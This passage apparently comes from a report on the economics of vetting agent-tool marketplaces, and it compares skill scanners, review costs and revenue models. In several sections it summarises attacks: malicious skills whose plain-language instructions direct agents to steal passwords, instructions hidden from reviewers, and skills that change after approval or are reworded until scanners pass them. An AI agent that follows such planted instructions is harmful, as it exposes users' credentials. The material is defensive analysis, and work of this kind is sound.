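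Many of the publishers were repeat offenders. Publishers with at least one malicious extension had nearly five on average, and 30 publishers had more than 100 each. One publisher of new-tab wallpapers still had 434 extensions in the store in May 2023, after Google had removed 1,041 of its others for malware. Google's policy is to suspend accounts that repeatedly break its rules, but Moreno and colleagues found 663 publishers that still had at least one suspect extension listed after several of their others had been taken down.

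Moreno and colleagues also tested whether Google learned from its own decisions. They wrote software that groups extensions by what they do, based on each extension's settings and the browser functions it calls. If Google had removed one extension in a group, they treated the rest as probable rule-breakers. This gave them about 101,000 extensions, of which 86% closely resembled one that Google had already vetted and removed. Google eventually removed most of the 101,000, but 17,021 were still in the store when the study ended.

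The 86% is limited evidence about malware. In the largest groups, 83% of the extensions were new-tab pages, typically offering wallpapers of a football team or a pop star, and Google had removed most of those as spam or for other policy violations. The 17,021 is also a rough estimate. The software judged 83% of test pairs correctly, and some of the groups contained legacy apps that the researchers couldn't confidently call rule-breaking. Still, Hsu and colleagues found the same weakness by a different method. Nine screenshot tools shared an identical background script, and Google removed three of them for policy violations on three separate dates between January and March 2023, though none had changed in the meantime.

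Google probably had little to gain from comparing new extensions with old ones, or from closing the accounts of people it had caught several times. It is unlikely to have lacked the money or the skill. Extensions are mostly free, Google stopped handling payments for them in 2020, and users cannot see how thoroughly it vets them. Hua and Spier's model predicts this outcome when effort is hidden, although the case doesn't prove the model right. Google may also have considered wallpaper spam a low priority, or worried about removing honest extensions that share code with bad ones. Hsu and colleagues found a harmless extension that had the same code as a malicious one but lacked the permissions to do any damage.

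### A test of machine-learning detection

Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, trained three detectors on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 older ones that were still listed and that they assumed were harmless. One detector examined the code, another examined information about the extension, such as its permissions, its number of files and how many other extensions the publisher had, and the third used both. On extensions from the same collection that were not used in training, the third detector was right 98% of the time and caught 95% of the malware. A complete check took less than a second.

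The researchers then ran the detectors on 35,462 extensions released or updated in 2023, all of which had passed Google's vetting. All three detectors flagged the same 1,131 as malicious. Google had independently removed 28 of these by the following May. The researchers examined another 200 by hand, which took from a few minutes to several hours each, and found that 40 were malicious, including six that stole login details for popular websites.

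About four out of five of the 200 flagged extensions that a person examined were not clearly malicious. Those 200 came from groups of similar extensions rather than a random sample, so the proportion may differ across all 1,131 that were flagged. The test was also harder than an operator's job, because Google had already removed the more obvious malware. But Google's vetting had missed all 40 of the malicious extensions, which had 11 million users.

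The detectors did so much worse outside the laboratory because malware changes, and a scanner trained on older attacks can miss most new ones. When the researchers left all 2023 malware out of the training data, the detectors missed 54% to 79% of it, compared with 4% to 6% of older malware.

Commercial scanners did even worse. The researchers sent all 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, which runs files through more than 70 security products. Only 173 (2.4%) were flagged by two or more products. ClawHub has relied on VirusTotal since February 2026. VirusTotal may do better with skills than with browser extensions, but a skill it marks as clean is not necessarily safe.

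Rosenzweig and colleagues reported the 40 extensions to Google in May 2024, and Google acknowledged some of the findings in August. By September 2025, 17 were no longer in the store, publishers had updated another 17, and six remained unchanged. ClawHub, a small open-source project, removed five skills after Unit 42 reported them. It seems to have handled its reports more completely than Google did, although it had far fewer.

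### What carries over to agent tools

Marketplaces for agent tools almost certainly face the same problem of products changing after approval. Apple makes publishers resubmit every update and forbids apps from downloading code that would change their purpose, yet it still had to remove nearly 59,000 apps that changed after approval. Skill marketplaces are more exposed because a skill can openly take its instructions from a remote server. The malicious skills on skills.sh used the same trick as the calculator apps in Apple's store.

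The findings on repeat offenders should also apply to agent marketplaces. Almost all the malicious skills that Koi first found on ClawHub seemed to come from one campaign, so comparing each new skill with known bad ones might have caught a large share of them. Attackers would adapt, since a language model can reword a skill in seconds. Banning publishers works only if getting a new identity takes money or effort. Apple charges $99 a year to distribute apps and asks for a payment card, a name and an address, but plenty of fraudsters still got into its store. Free accounts won't keep thieves out, and an entry fee alone is unlikely to.

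User reports will probably be even less useful for agent tools than they were for extensions. Someone who installs a browser extension may notice strange advertisements, but when an agent runs a script, the user often sees only the finished task. User reporting, ClawHub's first response to the attacks, was therefore a weak remedy. Rival publishers may be better informants because they know the product and have a reason to complain. Apple received enough such tips that its staff called them "UTB", for throwing another app "under the bus".

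Malware that gets past review is likely to do more damage in a skill marketplace than in an app or extension store. Chrome automatically disables an extension on users' computers once Google labels it as malware, although Moreno and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if the publisher withdraws the extension first. Skills can't be recalled at all. They may also run outside any sandbox, whereas a malicious iPhone app still runs inside one.

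Apple's reviewers can compare what an app does with the permissions it requests, which helps them catch problems such as a tic-tac-toe game that requests camera access. Skills often come with no meaningful list of permissions. If an agent developer required skills to declare their permissions and enforced those limits, skills would be easier to review and could do less damage.

Apple's finances are also unusual. It sells the phones and takes a commission on many purchases, so it can afford hundreds of reviewers and has a valuable reputation to protect. The few companies that both sell agents and run marketplaces for them may be in a similar position. The Chrome Web Store is a better comparison for independent directories of free skills, although it too is run by one of the world's richest companies, Google.

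Finally, most iPhone users have few other places to get apps, so a rejection by Apple keeps an app away from nearly all of them, whereas the publisher of a rejected skill can list it elsewhere the same day. On Macs, Apple has a system that doesn't depend on controlling the store. It scans software that publishers distribute themselves and *notarises* it, certifying that the scan found nothing harmful, and Macs warn users about software without this certificate. The court thought Apple could add human review to such a system and apply it to iPhones, since Apple can review an app and then let the publisher distribute it anywhere. An agent developer could similarly have its agent warn users about any skill the developer had not checked, whichever marketplace it came from. The developer would need checks that work on written instructions as well as on code.

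## What checking agent tools achieves and costs

Written instructions are harder to check than code because a harmful sentence can look exactly like a useful one. A skill that tells an agent to read a file of passwords might be managing them or stealing them. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 157 malicious skills in two large directories, containing 632 security problems. The main instruction files, which are mostly plain language, contained 84% of these problems. Scripts contained less than 9%, so a scanner that read only scripts would have missed more than 90% of the problems.

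The effect of an instruction also depends on the agent that reads it. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated malicious skills and had a real coding agent run each one in a sandbox. Attacks written as code worked 94.5% of the time, while those written as instructions worked 75.8% of the time because the agent did not always follow them. So a reviewer who tests a skill and sees nothing wrong can't be sure that another model would behave the same way.

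Some publishers also hide instructions from the people who check their skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) examines this practice in an analysis of 35,878 skills. The sample is large but not random, because it consists of skills submitted to VirusTotal. In the data Liu and colleagues collected in January, hidden instructions made up only 16 of the 632 problems, so most attackers were not yet hiding their instructions.

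The security company ESET points out that a developer could make a useful skill malicious for one day after it was approved, then change it back before anyone noticed. The cloned skills that TechRadar covered in August 2026 also became harmful only later.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to be the publisher. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that the listings for 121 skills on two directories, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, pointed to seven abandoned code repositories. Anyone who registered the old account names could have replaced the skills. ClawHub avoids this by hosting the files itself, which takes storage space but no expertise in detecting malware.

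### Three scanners on ClawHub

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills, almost everything public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

| Scanner | What it mainly looks for | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and disreputable web addresses in the skill's files | 5,225 | 8% |
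| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords | 4,434 | 7% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Instructions that give the agent too much power or don't match the description | 32,856 | 49% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills, but 82% of these were flagged by only one. All three flagged only 468 skills, or 0.7% of the total. Koc and colleagues found the most overlap between static analysis and SkillSpector, which both flagged 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

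These percentages make the disagreement look slightly worse than it is, because SkillSpector flags many more skills than the others. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their agreement would have been only 16%, compared with the actual 9.4%. A fairer measure is the share of VirusTotal's flagged skills that SkillSpector also flagged, which was 63%, compared with 49% of all skills. A VirusTotal flag is therefore weak evidence that SkillSpector will flag the same skill.

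Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things, and the results support this. ClawHub gives a language model the scanners' findings and information about where the skill came from, and the model reaches a final verdict. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the 206 skills judged "malicious", while SkillSpector had flagged only 7%. Among the 25,504 skills judged "suspicious", VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%.

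Many of the suspicious skills are probably not attacks. One, a remote control for Roku televisions written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, accepts commands through channels that its description doesn't properly disclose. A health-data skill got a clean verdict despite a SkillSpector risk score of 100, because it disclosed the sensitive data it handled.

The study can't show which scanner is most accurate, because GPT-5.5 produced almost all of the final verdicts and Koc and colleagues released no human judgments to compare them with. The results do show that an operator that relies on one scanner will miss whatever that scanner doesn't look for, but that blocking everything flagged by any of the three would remove more than half of its marketplace.

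### How many skills are malicious

Scanners can give an alarming impression of how common malicious skills are. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. OpenClaw's own scanner failed 42% of the ClawHub skills it checked, while the three scanners that skills.sh used failed 14%, 8% and 4%. VirusTotal failed 36% of ClawHub skills, but Koc and colleagues found that this rate had fallen to 8% by the end of May. ClawHub grew about fourfold in between, and VirusTotal may have changed its rules, but a fall that large suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on the scanner's settings.

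An early study, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), found security vulnerabilities in 26% of skills but did not establish whether any were deliberate. In several later counts, researchers tried to separate malicious skills from carelessly written ones. *MalSkills* (2026) describes an automated detector whose warnings researchers checked by hand. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) covers the largest count.

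| Source | Skills examined | Who or what decided | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Sandbox tests, then two researchers | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Detector, then researchers | 400 (0.27%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | ClawHub's automated verdict | 206 (0.31%) |
| Expert Insights, on ESET | About 900,000 | ESET's analysis | Over 3,000 (0.33%) |

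These four counts used different methods and mostly covered different marketplaces, but all found that between 0.1% and 0.4% of skills were malicious. Koi found a far higher share, 12%, on ClawHub in February, when a single campaign was flooding the marketplace. One attacker was also behind more than half of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. An operator could easily see almost no malware for months and then hundreds of malicious skills in a week.

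The true numbers are probably higher. Koc and colleagues counted only skills that were still public, so they missed any ClawHub had already removed. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in sandboxes, for up to a minute at a time, and read the 762 that did something worrying. They then checked a sample of the skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and 93% contained triggers that hadn't fired within the minute. If one in ten of those triggers belonged to a real attack, the total would be more than three times as high.

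### Checking a skill against its project

Holzbauer and colleagues think scanners raise so many false alarms because they examine each skill in isolation. A script that probes other computers looks suspicious by itself but normal in a project for testing network security. To test this, they took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 classifier had rated as high risk, and had a language model compare 2,887 of them with the surrounding project's documentation and code. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

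That is 0.52% of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. It is also unclear how many real attacks the method dismissed. The comparison mainly tests whether the surrounding project looks legitimate, so a malicious skill in a respectable-looking project may pass. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), the fake coding skills in the November campaign kept all the functions of the popular skills they imitated. They might well have passed this test.

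Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them harmless. With a sample that small, as many as 15% of the flagged projects could still be malicious. The study is good evidence that most warnings are false, but much weaker evidence that an operator can safely ignore the warnings that a language model labels as false alarms.

### What human review would cost

An example shows why false alarms matter so much. Suppose a marketplace has 50,000 skills, of which 1% are harmful, and a scanner catches 90% of the harmful skills but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

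- Of the 500 harmful skills, the scanner catches 450 and misses 50.
- Of the 49,500 harmless skills, it flags 2,475.
- Only 450 of its 2,925 warnings, about 15%, are right.

If a reviewer spends half an hour on each warning and costs $60 an hour, one pass through the marketplace costs about $88,000, or $195 for each harmful skill found.

If 0.3% of skills were harmful, which is closer to the counts above than the assumed 1%, the scanner would catch 135 harmful skills and still flag about 2,490 harmless ones. Only 5% of its warnings would be right, and finding each harmful skill would cost $584, because more of the budget goes to clearing innocent publishers when attacks are rarer.

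The assumptions about accuracy are generous too. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. None caught at least 90% of the malicious skills while wrongly flagging 5% or fewer of the harmless ones. The table applies the results for four of the set-ups to a marketplace of 50,000 skills, 150 of them harmful, with the same reviewers.

| Scanner | Harmful skills caught | False-positive rate | Caught, out of 150 | False alarms | Cost of human review |
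|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 90% | 5% | 135 | 2,490 | $79,000 |
| Sentry, with a language model | 98% | 23% | 148 | 11,700 | $355,000 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 87% | 16% | 130 | 7,730 | $236,000 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29% | 2% | 43 | 1,020 | $32,000 |
| VirusTotal | 22% | 0.1% | 32 | 50 | $2,500 |

An operator that uses VirusTotal pays very little but misses nearly four fifths of the harmful skills. Sentry's scanner misses almost none, but the operator's staff must read nearly 12,000 warnings to find 148 harmful skills, which takes about three people a full year.

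These rates would differ in a real marketplace. Guo and colleagues deliberately included many kinds of attack that are still rare, and VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when they counted only malicious skills found in the wild. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, so a scanner that recognised those accounts' skills would score very well until a new attacker appeared. The false-positive rates may also be inaccurate. The harmless skills were among ClawHub's most popular and had passed its screening, which includes VirusTotal, so VirusTotal was unlikely to flag many of them.

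The scanners may also improve quickly. Sentry's scanner ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Tencent's on GPT-5.4-mini, both small, cheap models much weaker than the best available now.

### The cost of updates

The $88,000 in the first example covers checking each skill once. If publishers update every skill monthly and the operator checks each update from scratch, the cost rises to about $1.05 million a year. If only a quarter of the skills change each month, the yearly work equals checking every skill three times and costs $263,000.

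An operator can save much of this $263,000 by reading only what has changed in each update. If that takes six minutes instead of thirty, the cost falls to about $53,000. But a patient attacker can spread an attack over several updates, each of which looks innocent. Reading updates also does nothing about skills that take their instructions from a remote server.

Tools are easier to check in an enterprise catalogue, because its operator can offer a few hundred tools instead of 50,000 and delay updates until someone has read them. A public marketplace that delayed updates this way would also delay security fixes for everyone.

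### Cheaper review by language models

The best evidence on the price of AI review comes from Holzbauer and colleagues, who paid slightly less than one cent to compare a skill with its project, or about a fifth of a cent when the model could reuse parts of earlier requests. At the higher price, one pass over all 50,000 skills in the example would cost $485, the same as having a person review 16 warnings.

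The price was low partly because the model read so little. It read at most 200 lines of each skill's instructions and the project's introduction, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. An attacker could put the harmful part below those lines. But even a review that read a hundred times as much, at a hundred times the price, would cost only about a dollar per skill.

Some operators already use this kind of review. In February, VirusTotal (2026) began using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read a skill's instructions together with its scripts. The model summarises what the skill does, such as downloading code or accessing sensitive data, regardless of how it is described.

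*MalSkills* reports the most encouraging accuracy. Its detector flagged only 620 of about 150,000 skills, and researchers confirmed that 400 of these were malicious. About 65% of its warnings were right, compared with 15% in the first example. At the example's wages, one person could check all 620 for $18,600, or about $47 for each malicious skill found. The researchers read only the flagged skills, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

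A language model could also screen the scanner's warnings before people read them. Suppose that in the first example a model reviews the 2,925 warnings, correctly dismisses 90% of the false alarms, and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real attacks. People then read 675 warnings instead of 2,925, and the cost of human review falls from $88,000 to about $20,000. The operator misses 22 or 23 harmful skills that the scanner had caught. These error rates are invented, and the second is harder to measure because someone has to check the warnings that the model dismissed.

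Running skills in a sandbox is more reliable than reading them. Koc and colleagues consider it the most accurate method, though expensive to apply to a whole marketplace. Liu and colleagues limited the expense by running only the 4% of skills that a first scan flagged as suspicious. Their entire analysis of 98,380 skills took about 72 hours on one powerful server. Longer tests would catch more dormant triggers but would cost more.

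Costs can still limit how much people check. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers only 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, partly because scanning every listing would have cost too much. A volunteer who runs a directory may have a smaller budget than a research group, while for a company like Anthropic the cost of automated scanning is trivial.

### Whether stronger incentives would buy much more safety

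If checking is cheap and accurate, operators that now do little of it could prevent a lot of harm with modest effort, and even weak pressure might be enough to get them to start. Stronger pressure could be a mistake if checking is expensive or inaccurate, because operators could spend a lot and wrongly block many publishers while adding little safety.

Marketplace operators seem able to catch more malicious skills than they do now. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported ones in three marketplaces that already scanned their listings. The directories that Liu and colleagues studied had no central vetting, and their maintainers removed all 157 malicious skills once someone reported them. In both cases, a small team with ordinary resources found attacks that the operators had missed or never looked for.

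Accuracy is the harder problem, because an operator that fears liability can block everything the scanner flags instead of reviewing the warnings. Blocking costs almost nothing and, in the first example, removes 2,475 harmless skills. Reviewing the warnings by hand saves those skills for $88,000, or about $35 each. The operator of a free marketplace may decide that an obscure skill isn't worth $35 and block it. Adding a language model's second opinion lowers the cost to about $8 per harmless skill. Cheap AI review may therefore help honest publishers even more than buyers, and it makes operator liability easier to justify.

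Attackers will adapt to whatever checks operators use. Several scanners are open to the public, so an attacker can keep rewriting a skill until it passes. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that AIR's harmless test skill had passed several scanners. An operator can keep some of its checks secret and change them often, but that takes staff, and each new check becomes less useful as attackers learn to avoid it.

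More pressure would therefore probably improve safety a lot where operators now check little or nothing, because a good scanner and a second check by a language model cost little compared with the damage done by a skill that steals passwords. It would help less where operators already run several scanners. Most attacks that get past those scanners are new or begin after the review, and catching them requires continued monitoring and limits on what an installed skill can do.

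## Who pays for vetting under each revenue model

Monitoring a tool for as long as it stays listed costs money every year, which must come from publishers, buyers, sponsors or the operator's other business. If none of them funds the monitoring, the victims of harmful tools bear the losses.

### Commissions on publishers

On some marketplaces, publishers pay the operator a share of each sale. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, charges publishers this way on AgentExchange, formerly AppExchange. According to Salesforce's *How Is Revenue Shared in AgentExchange Checkout?*, its share is 15%, plus 30 cents per transaction if the customer pays by credit card. At 15%, a publisher that sells ten licences at $50 a month owes $75 a month. Some publishers whose products only exchange data with Salesforce may pay a fixed annual fee instead.

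Publishers must pass a security review before they can list a product on AgentExchange. Salesforce says it reinvests its share of their revenue in the platform and in marketing support, but doesn't say how much of that share pays for security reviews.

Amazon's cloud division charges much less on AWS Marketplace. It cut its fee to 3% for public subscriptions to online software, and for privately negotiated deals it charges 3% below $1 million, 2% from $1 million up to $10 million, and 1.5% at $10 million or more (AWS, 2024). Publishers can charge for some agent tools by usage or by contract (AWS, 2025). Microsoft and Google had already cut the commissions on their business-software marketplaces from 20% to 3% in 2021.

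Even a 3% commission on a $10,000 contract brings in $300, enough for ten half-hour reviews at the $60 an hour assumed earlier. A free skill brings in no commission, although it can steal passwords just as well as an expensive one. Commission income depends on a tool's price rather than on what the tool can access, which determines how much harm it could do.

Most of the commission also comes from publishers who are unlikely to be thieves, since a company that signs $10,000 contracts usually has a reputation and assets to lose. A marketplace funded by commissions would have to spend some of that money to properly vet free tools, whose publishers pay no commission.

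### Whether Apple's high commission buys good vetting

If high margins led to good vetting, Apple's App Store should be well vetted. Its headline commission is 30%, and the judge in Epic v. Apple found an expert's estimate that its operating margin was above 75% reasonable, though Apple disputed the estimate.

The UK Competition Appeal Tribunal also examined the App Store commission in *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc* (2025). Kent sued on behalf of about 36 million Apple device users and claimed between £1.2 billion and £2.2 billion, including interest. As part of its analysis, the tribunal allocated revenues and costs to the App Store, and it concluded that the commission was excessive and unfair.

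The tribunal then estimated that Apple should have charged 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for handling payments inside them, according to Monckton Chambers' *Class action on App Store succeeds against Apple* (2025), a summary from barristers who worked on the winning side. At the headline rate, Apple therefore overcharged the developer by £1.25 on a £10 app and by £2 on a £10 purchase inside an app. The tribunal found that developers passed half of the overcharge on to users.

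These percentages are estimates of a fair price, not of what Apple spends on review. As a rough estimate, if each of the 500 reviewers Apple had in 2021 cost $150,000 a year, they would cost $75 million in total, or about $8 for each submission in 2025. About 760,000 publishers paying Apple's $99 annual fee would cover this without any commission. Automated checks and the engineers who build them cost extra, but human review probably accounts for a small part of what Apple collects.

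Apple argued that its restrictions on developers protected users' safety, security and privacy. The tribunal considered whether this justified otherwise abusive conduct, but found that Apple had abused its dominant position. Apple said it would appeal.

App Review may still be useful even though the security defence failed. The case was about whether Apple could shut out other app stores and payment systems, and an operator can run a worthwhile review without a monopoly.

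An operator with high margins can afford to vet but may not have a reason to. If it cares only about profit, it hires another reviewer if that reviewer will protect more income than they cost, however much money it already has. With a high commission, the operator loses more income when a buyer leaves, which makes a good reputation more valuable, but it also loses more when it rejects a paying publisher. Apple could have doubled its reviewers' time per submission for about another $75 million. It may have judged that this would catch few extra bad apps, particularly those that turn harmful only after approval.

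### How the type of fee affects who gets in

The way an operator charges publishers can also affect how many of them it wants. Teh (2022), in *Platform Governance*, models a marketplace whose operator makes choices such as how many sellers to admit and what quality to require. Admitting more sellers gives buyers more choice and pushes prices down. This increases sales but reduces the sellers' profit on each one, as in this invented example:

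| Publishers admitted | Sales | Publishers' profit per sale, before the fee | Operator's income at $1 per sale | Operator's income at 20% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | $10 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 | 1,800 | $4 | $1,800 | $1,440 |

In one example, an operator that charges $1 per sale admits 20 publishers, while one that takes a fifth of publishers' profits admits only five, even though buyers would prefer the wider choice and lower prices. In the 2020 draft of the paper, Teh finds that operators whose interests match the sellers' tend to admit too few sellers. A fee per sale avoids this error in the example, but it can distort other decisions. For instance, an operator that mainly wants more sales might give price too much weight in its search results and steer buyers towards cheap tools that don't suit them.

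Salesforce and AWS usually take a share of revenue rather than profit. The difference is small for software, because serving one more customer costs the publisher very little. In Teh's model, such a commission gives an operator a reason to protect its sellers from competition, and a demanding review could be a respectable way to do so. Subscriptions, device sales and advertising have the same effect as a fee per sale, so a company that earns money from an agent would prefer many competing tools.

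The main version of Teh's model assumes that enforcing its rules costs the operator nothing, and leaves out harm to bystanders. It is therefore more useful for predicting whether an operator will be too willing to exclude honest publishers than how hard it will look for malware.

### Operators that pay from their other business

Companies that sell an agent can treat their marketplace as part of the cost of making the agent attractive. In March 2026 Anthropic opened a marketplace where corporate customers can buy software built on its models from companies such as Snowflake, Harvey and Replit. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils Amazon-Inspired Marketplace for AI Software* (2026), Anthropic takes no commission. Customers who have committed to spend a certain amount with Anthropic can use part of it on these products. That probably makes customers more willing to make large commitments,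 so Anthropic can benefit without charging a commission.

Anthropic also runs a public directory of plugins. Its submission instructions mention no listing fee, though publishers need an eligible Claude plan. Anthropic checks every version of a plugin against its rules and runs a security scan before the version goes live. A human reviewer reads versions with certain findings, and by default a reviewer also has to publish each version that passes. An organisation can make at most ten submissions in 24 hours, which slows an attacker with only one account.

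Anthropic uses human review mainly for the tools that its own customers are likely to want. In its separate directory of connectors, which are MCP servers, a new listing gets an automated scan and a "Community" label. Anthropic may then select listings that seem highly useful to Claude users for "Verified" review, in which people test each function. Publishers cannot apply or pay for this review, so Anthropic avoids the conflict of interest that certifiers have when publishers pay them. But the most useful tools aren't always the most dangerous, and an obscure server with access to a company's email may need more scrutiny than a popular weather server. Anthropic also warns that the Verified label is not a security audit.

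Microsoft pays for checks on every extension to VS Code, its free code editor, and all users get the same protection at no charge. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, several antivirus engines scan each new extension and each update before Microsoft publishes it. Microsoft also runs extensions in an isolated virtual machine to see what they do, and rejects any that contain passwords or other secrets. If Microsoft later blocks an extension as malicious, VS Code automatically uninstalls it.

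This seems to need surprisingly little human labour. In June, Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (Sean, 2025) reported that the company had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code so far that year and removed 110. That is about six reviews a week, with four out of five leading to a removal. By comparison, only 15% of the warnings were right in the earlier skill scanner example.

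A scanner can produce few false alarms because it misses a lot of malware, as VirusTotal did with Chrome extensions. VS Code users had reported more than 100 extensions by June 2025, and Microsoft's checks did not stop the malicious version of Nx Console in May 2026. Microsoft's example shows that an operator can afford to scan everything for everyone, but it doesn't show that the scanning catches most attacks.

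### Anthropic's scan for Enterprise customers

Buyers can also pay for vetting themselves. Posit, a data-science software company, sells a private catalogue that can serve both public and internal plugins. The catalogue keeps plugins at a snapshot the customer controls (Allen, 2026, *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager*). This prevents unexpected updates, but someone still has to decide whether the snapshot is safe.

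Anthropic includes one of its checks, security scanning for skills and plugins, only in its Enterprise plan for large organisations. According to its *Release notes* (2026), Anthropic opened a plugin marketplace to Team and Enterprise customers in February and added the scanning on 6 August.

Whenever someone uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Claude scans its contents and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. A fail blocks the tool unless someone with permission overrides it. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, only Enterprise plans include the scan, at no extra cost. Since 2 October it has been on by default for organisations that hadn't already chosen a setting. Anthropic gives no reason for leaving out the other plans.

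In Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Priscilla Li accuses Anthropic of exposing companies of every size to risk while selling protection only to big ones. By Li's account, an Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats, so a company with ten employees would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. The criticism is reasonable for tools that employees bring in from elsewhere, but it overlooks Anthropic's checks on its public directory, which protect customers on every plan. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, even Enterprise customers get no scan for skills they upload through its developer interface.

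| How the tool arrives | Enterprise plan | Other plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin from Anthropic's public directory | Scanned before listing | Scanned before listing |
| Third-party skill or plugin that an employee uploads | Scanned if the feature is on | Not scanned |
| Skill uploaded through the developer interface | Not scanned | Not scanned |
| MCP server that an employee connects from outside the directory | Not scanned | Not scanned |

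The scan also leaves out Enterprise customers that use Anthropic's settings for health data, hold their own encryption keys or don't allow Anthropic to retain their data. These customers have some of the most sensitive information. Their data rules may make it hard for Anthropic to copy files into a separate environment for scanning, but this is a guess.

### When charging for safety makes sense

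Charging a buyer for a check is efficient if each buyer's check costs a significant amount and the buyer would suffer most of the harm from an unsafe tool. If a bank wants a security expert to read every skill its staff write, it should pay for the expert. Nobody else gains much from that work, and the bank can compare the fee with the losses it expects to avoid.

Anthropic's scan doesn't fit this description well. By Holzbauer and colleagues' figures, even a thorough AI review of a skill costs only about a dollar. Anthropic also saves each result, so a repeat upload of the same skill needs no new scan. Computing cost is therefore unlikely to be why Anthropic limits the scan to one plan.

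More plausibly, the scan may help sell the Enterprise plan, or Anthropic may want to try a new feature on customers whose security staff can deal with its mistakes. Large customers' fees may also have funded a scanner that would otherwise not exist. That would justify charging someone for the scanner, but it doesn't justify withholding it from small companies once extending it to them costs so little.

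The case for charging for scans is weaker still when some of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose scanning a small company's tools for a year costs the operator $20 and prevents $1,000 of expected harm, $300 to the company and $700 to its customers. If the company has to pay $500 more for a better plan to get the scan, a sensible company will refuse, because it stands to lose only $300 without it. Its customers then bear an expected loss of $700 that the company had no reason to consider, and society loses $1,000 to save $20. Better information about the risk wouldn't change the company's decision.

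An operator that sells protection separately also has a mixed incentive, since buyers are more likely to pay if the unprotected version seems dangerous. There is no sign that Anthropic has neglected its public directory for this reason. An operator that earned most of its income from security upgrades would be more tempted to do this.

### Sponsors

Registries that sell nothing depend on outside funding. Package registries have done so for much longer than agent marketplaces. Microsoft owns npm through GitHub and can fund it from other income. PyPI belongs to the Python Software Foundation, a non-profit that relies heavily on donations, sponsorship and free computing from technology companies.

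In September 2025 the organisations behind PyPI, Maven Central, crates.io and several other registries published a joint statement, *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free*. They complained that companies account for most of the use while a small group of benefactors pays for it, and that users expect ever more security without paying more. Among other remedies, they proposed that companies contribute in proportion to their use and that heavy users pay for better service, while ordinary use stays free.

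Charging heavy users would suit agent registries better than charging publishers, because it would not drive away people who publish free tools, and because the companies that install the most tools generally gain the most from vetting. Voluntary contributions are less dependable, since companies benefit from a registry's scanning whether or not they help pay for it.

Sponsors can also attach conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation turned down a $1.5 million US government grant because the terms would have restricted the foundation's diversity programmes. The grant would have paid for tools to automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI. The foundation's annual budget was only about $5 million, so it could not easily replace the money.

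Some sponsors give services instead of money. VirusTotal provides scans for ClawHub, and NVIDIA helps with screening. These services would be expensive for a small open-source project to reproduce. The two companies gain publicity and a close view of new attacks, but if they lost interest, ClawHub would have to pay for replacements or do without.

### Victims

If nobody pays for vetting, the people injured by harmful tools bear the losses. This is normal in unvetted plugin marketplaces hosted by hobbyists, and it can also happen when a tool gets past a well-funded operator's checks. Anthropic reviews its directory but states in its publisher terms that it is "not obligated to monitor" what publishers list. Publishers must also compensate Anthropic for claims that arise from their tools. That promise is worth little if the publisher has no assets to collect, and it doesn't guarantee that victims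 will be paid.

Leaving the cost with victims can also cost more in total than protecting them. Suppose a free directory has 10,000 users and could protect them for $10,000 a year. Without the protection, five of them lose $20,000 each. Each user would be better off paying $1 to avoid an average loss of $10, but a free directory has no simple way to collect it. People whose personal data is on those users' computers have even less say, because they have no dealings with the directory.

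## How competition between marketplaces affects screening

Competition may lead a careless operator to start vetting, because its users can leave for a safer marketplace. But users may instead go wherever they can find the tool they want, and strict vetting reduces the number of listings and delays new ones. Competition could therefore favor either the safest marketplace or the one with the most listings and the shortest delays.

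In the earlier example of a marketplace with 50,000 skills, 150 of them harmful, blocking everything the scanner flags would remove 135 harmful skills and about 2,490 harmless ones. Someone who searches for one of the harmless skills will see that it's missing and may get it from a rival, but nobody will notice the attacks that blocking prevented. Human reviewers could clear most of the harmless skills, but only after a delay, and a publisher with an urgent fix may prefer a marketplace that lists it within minutes.

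### Catalogue sizes and listing rules

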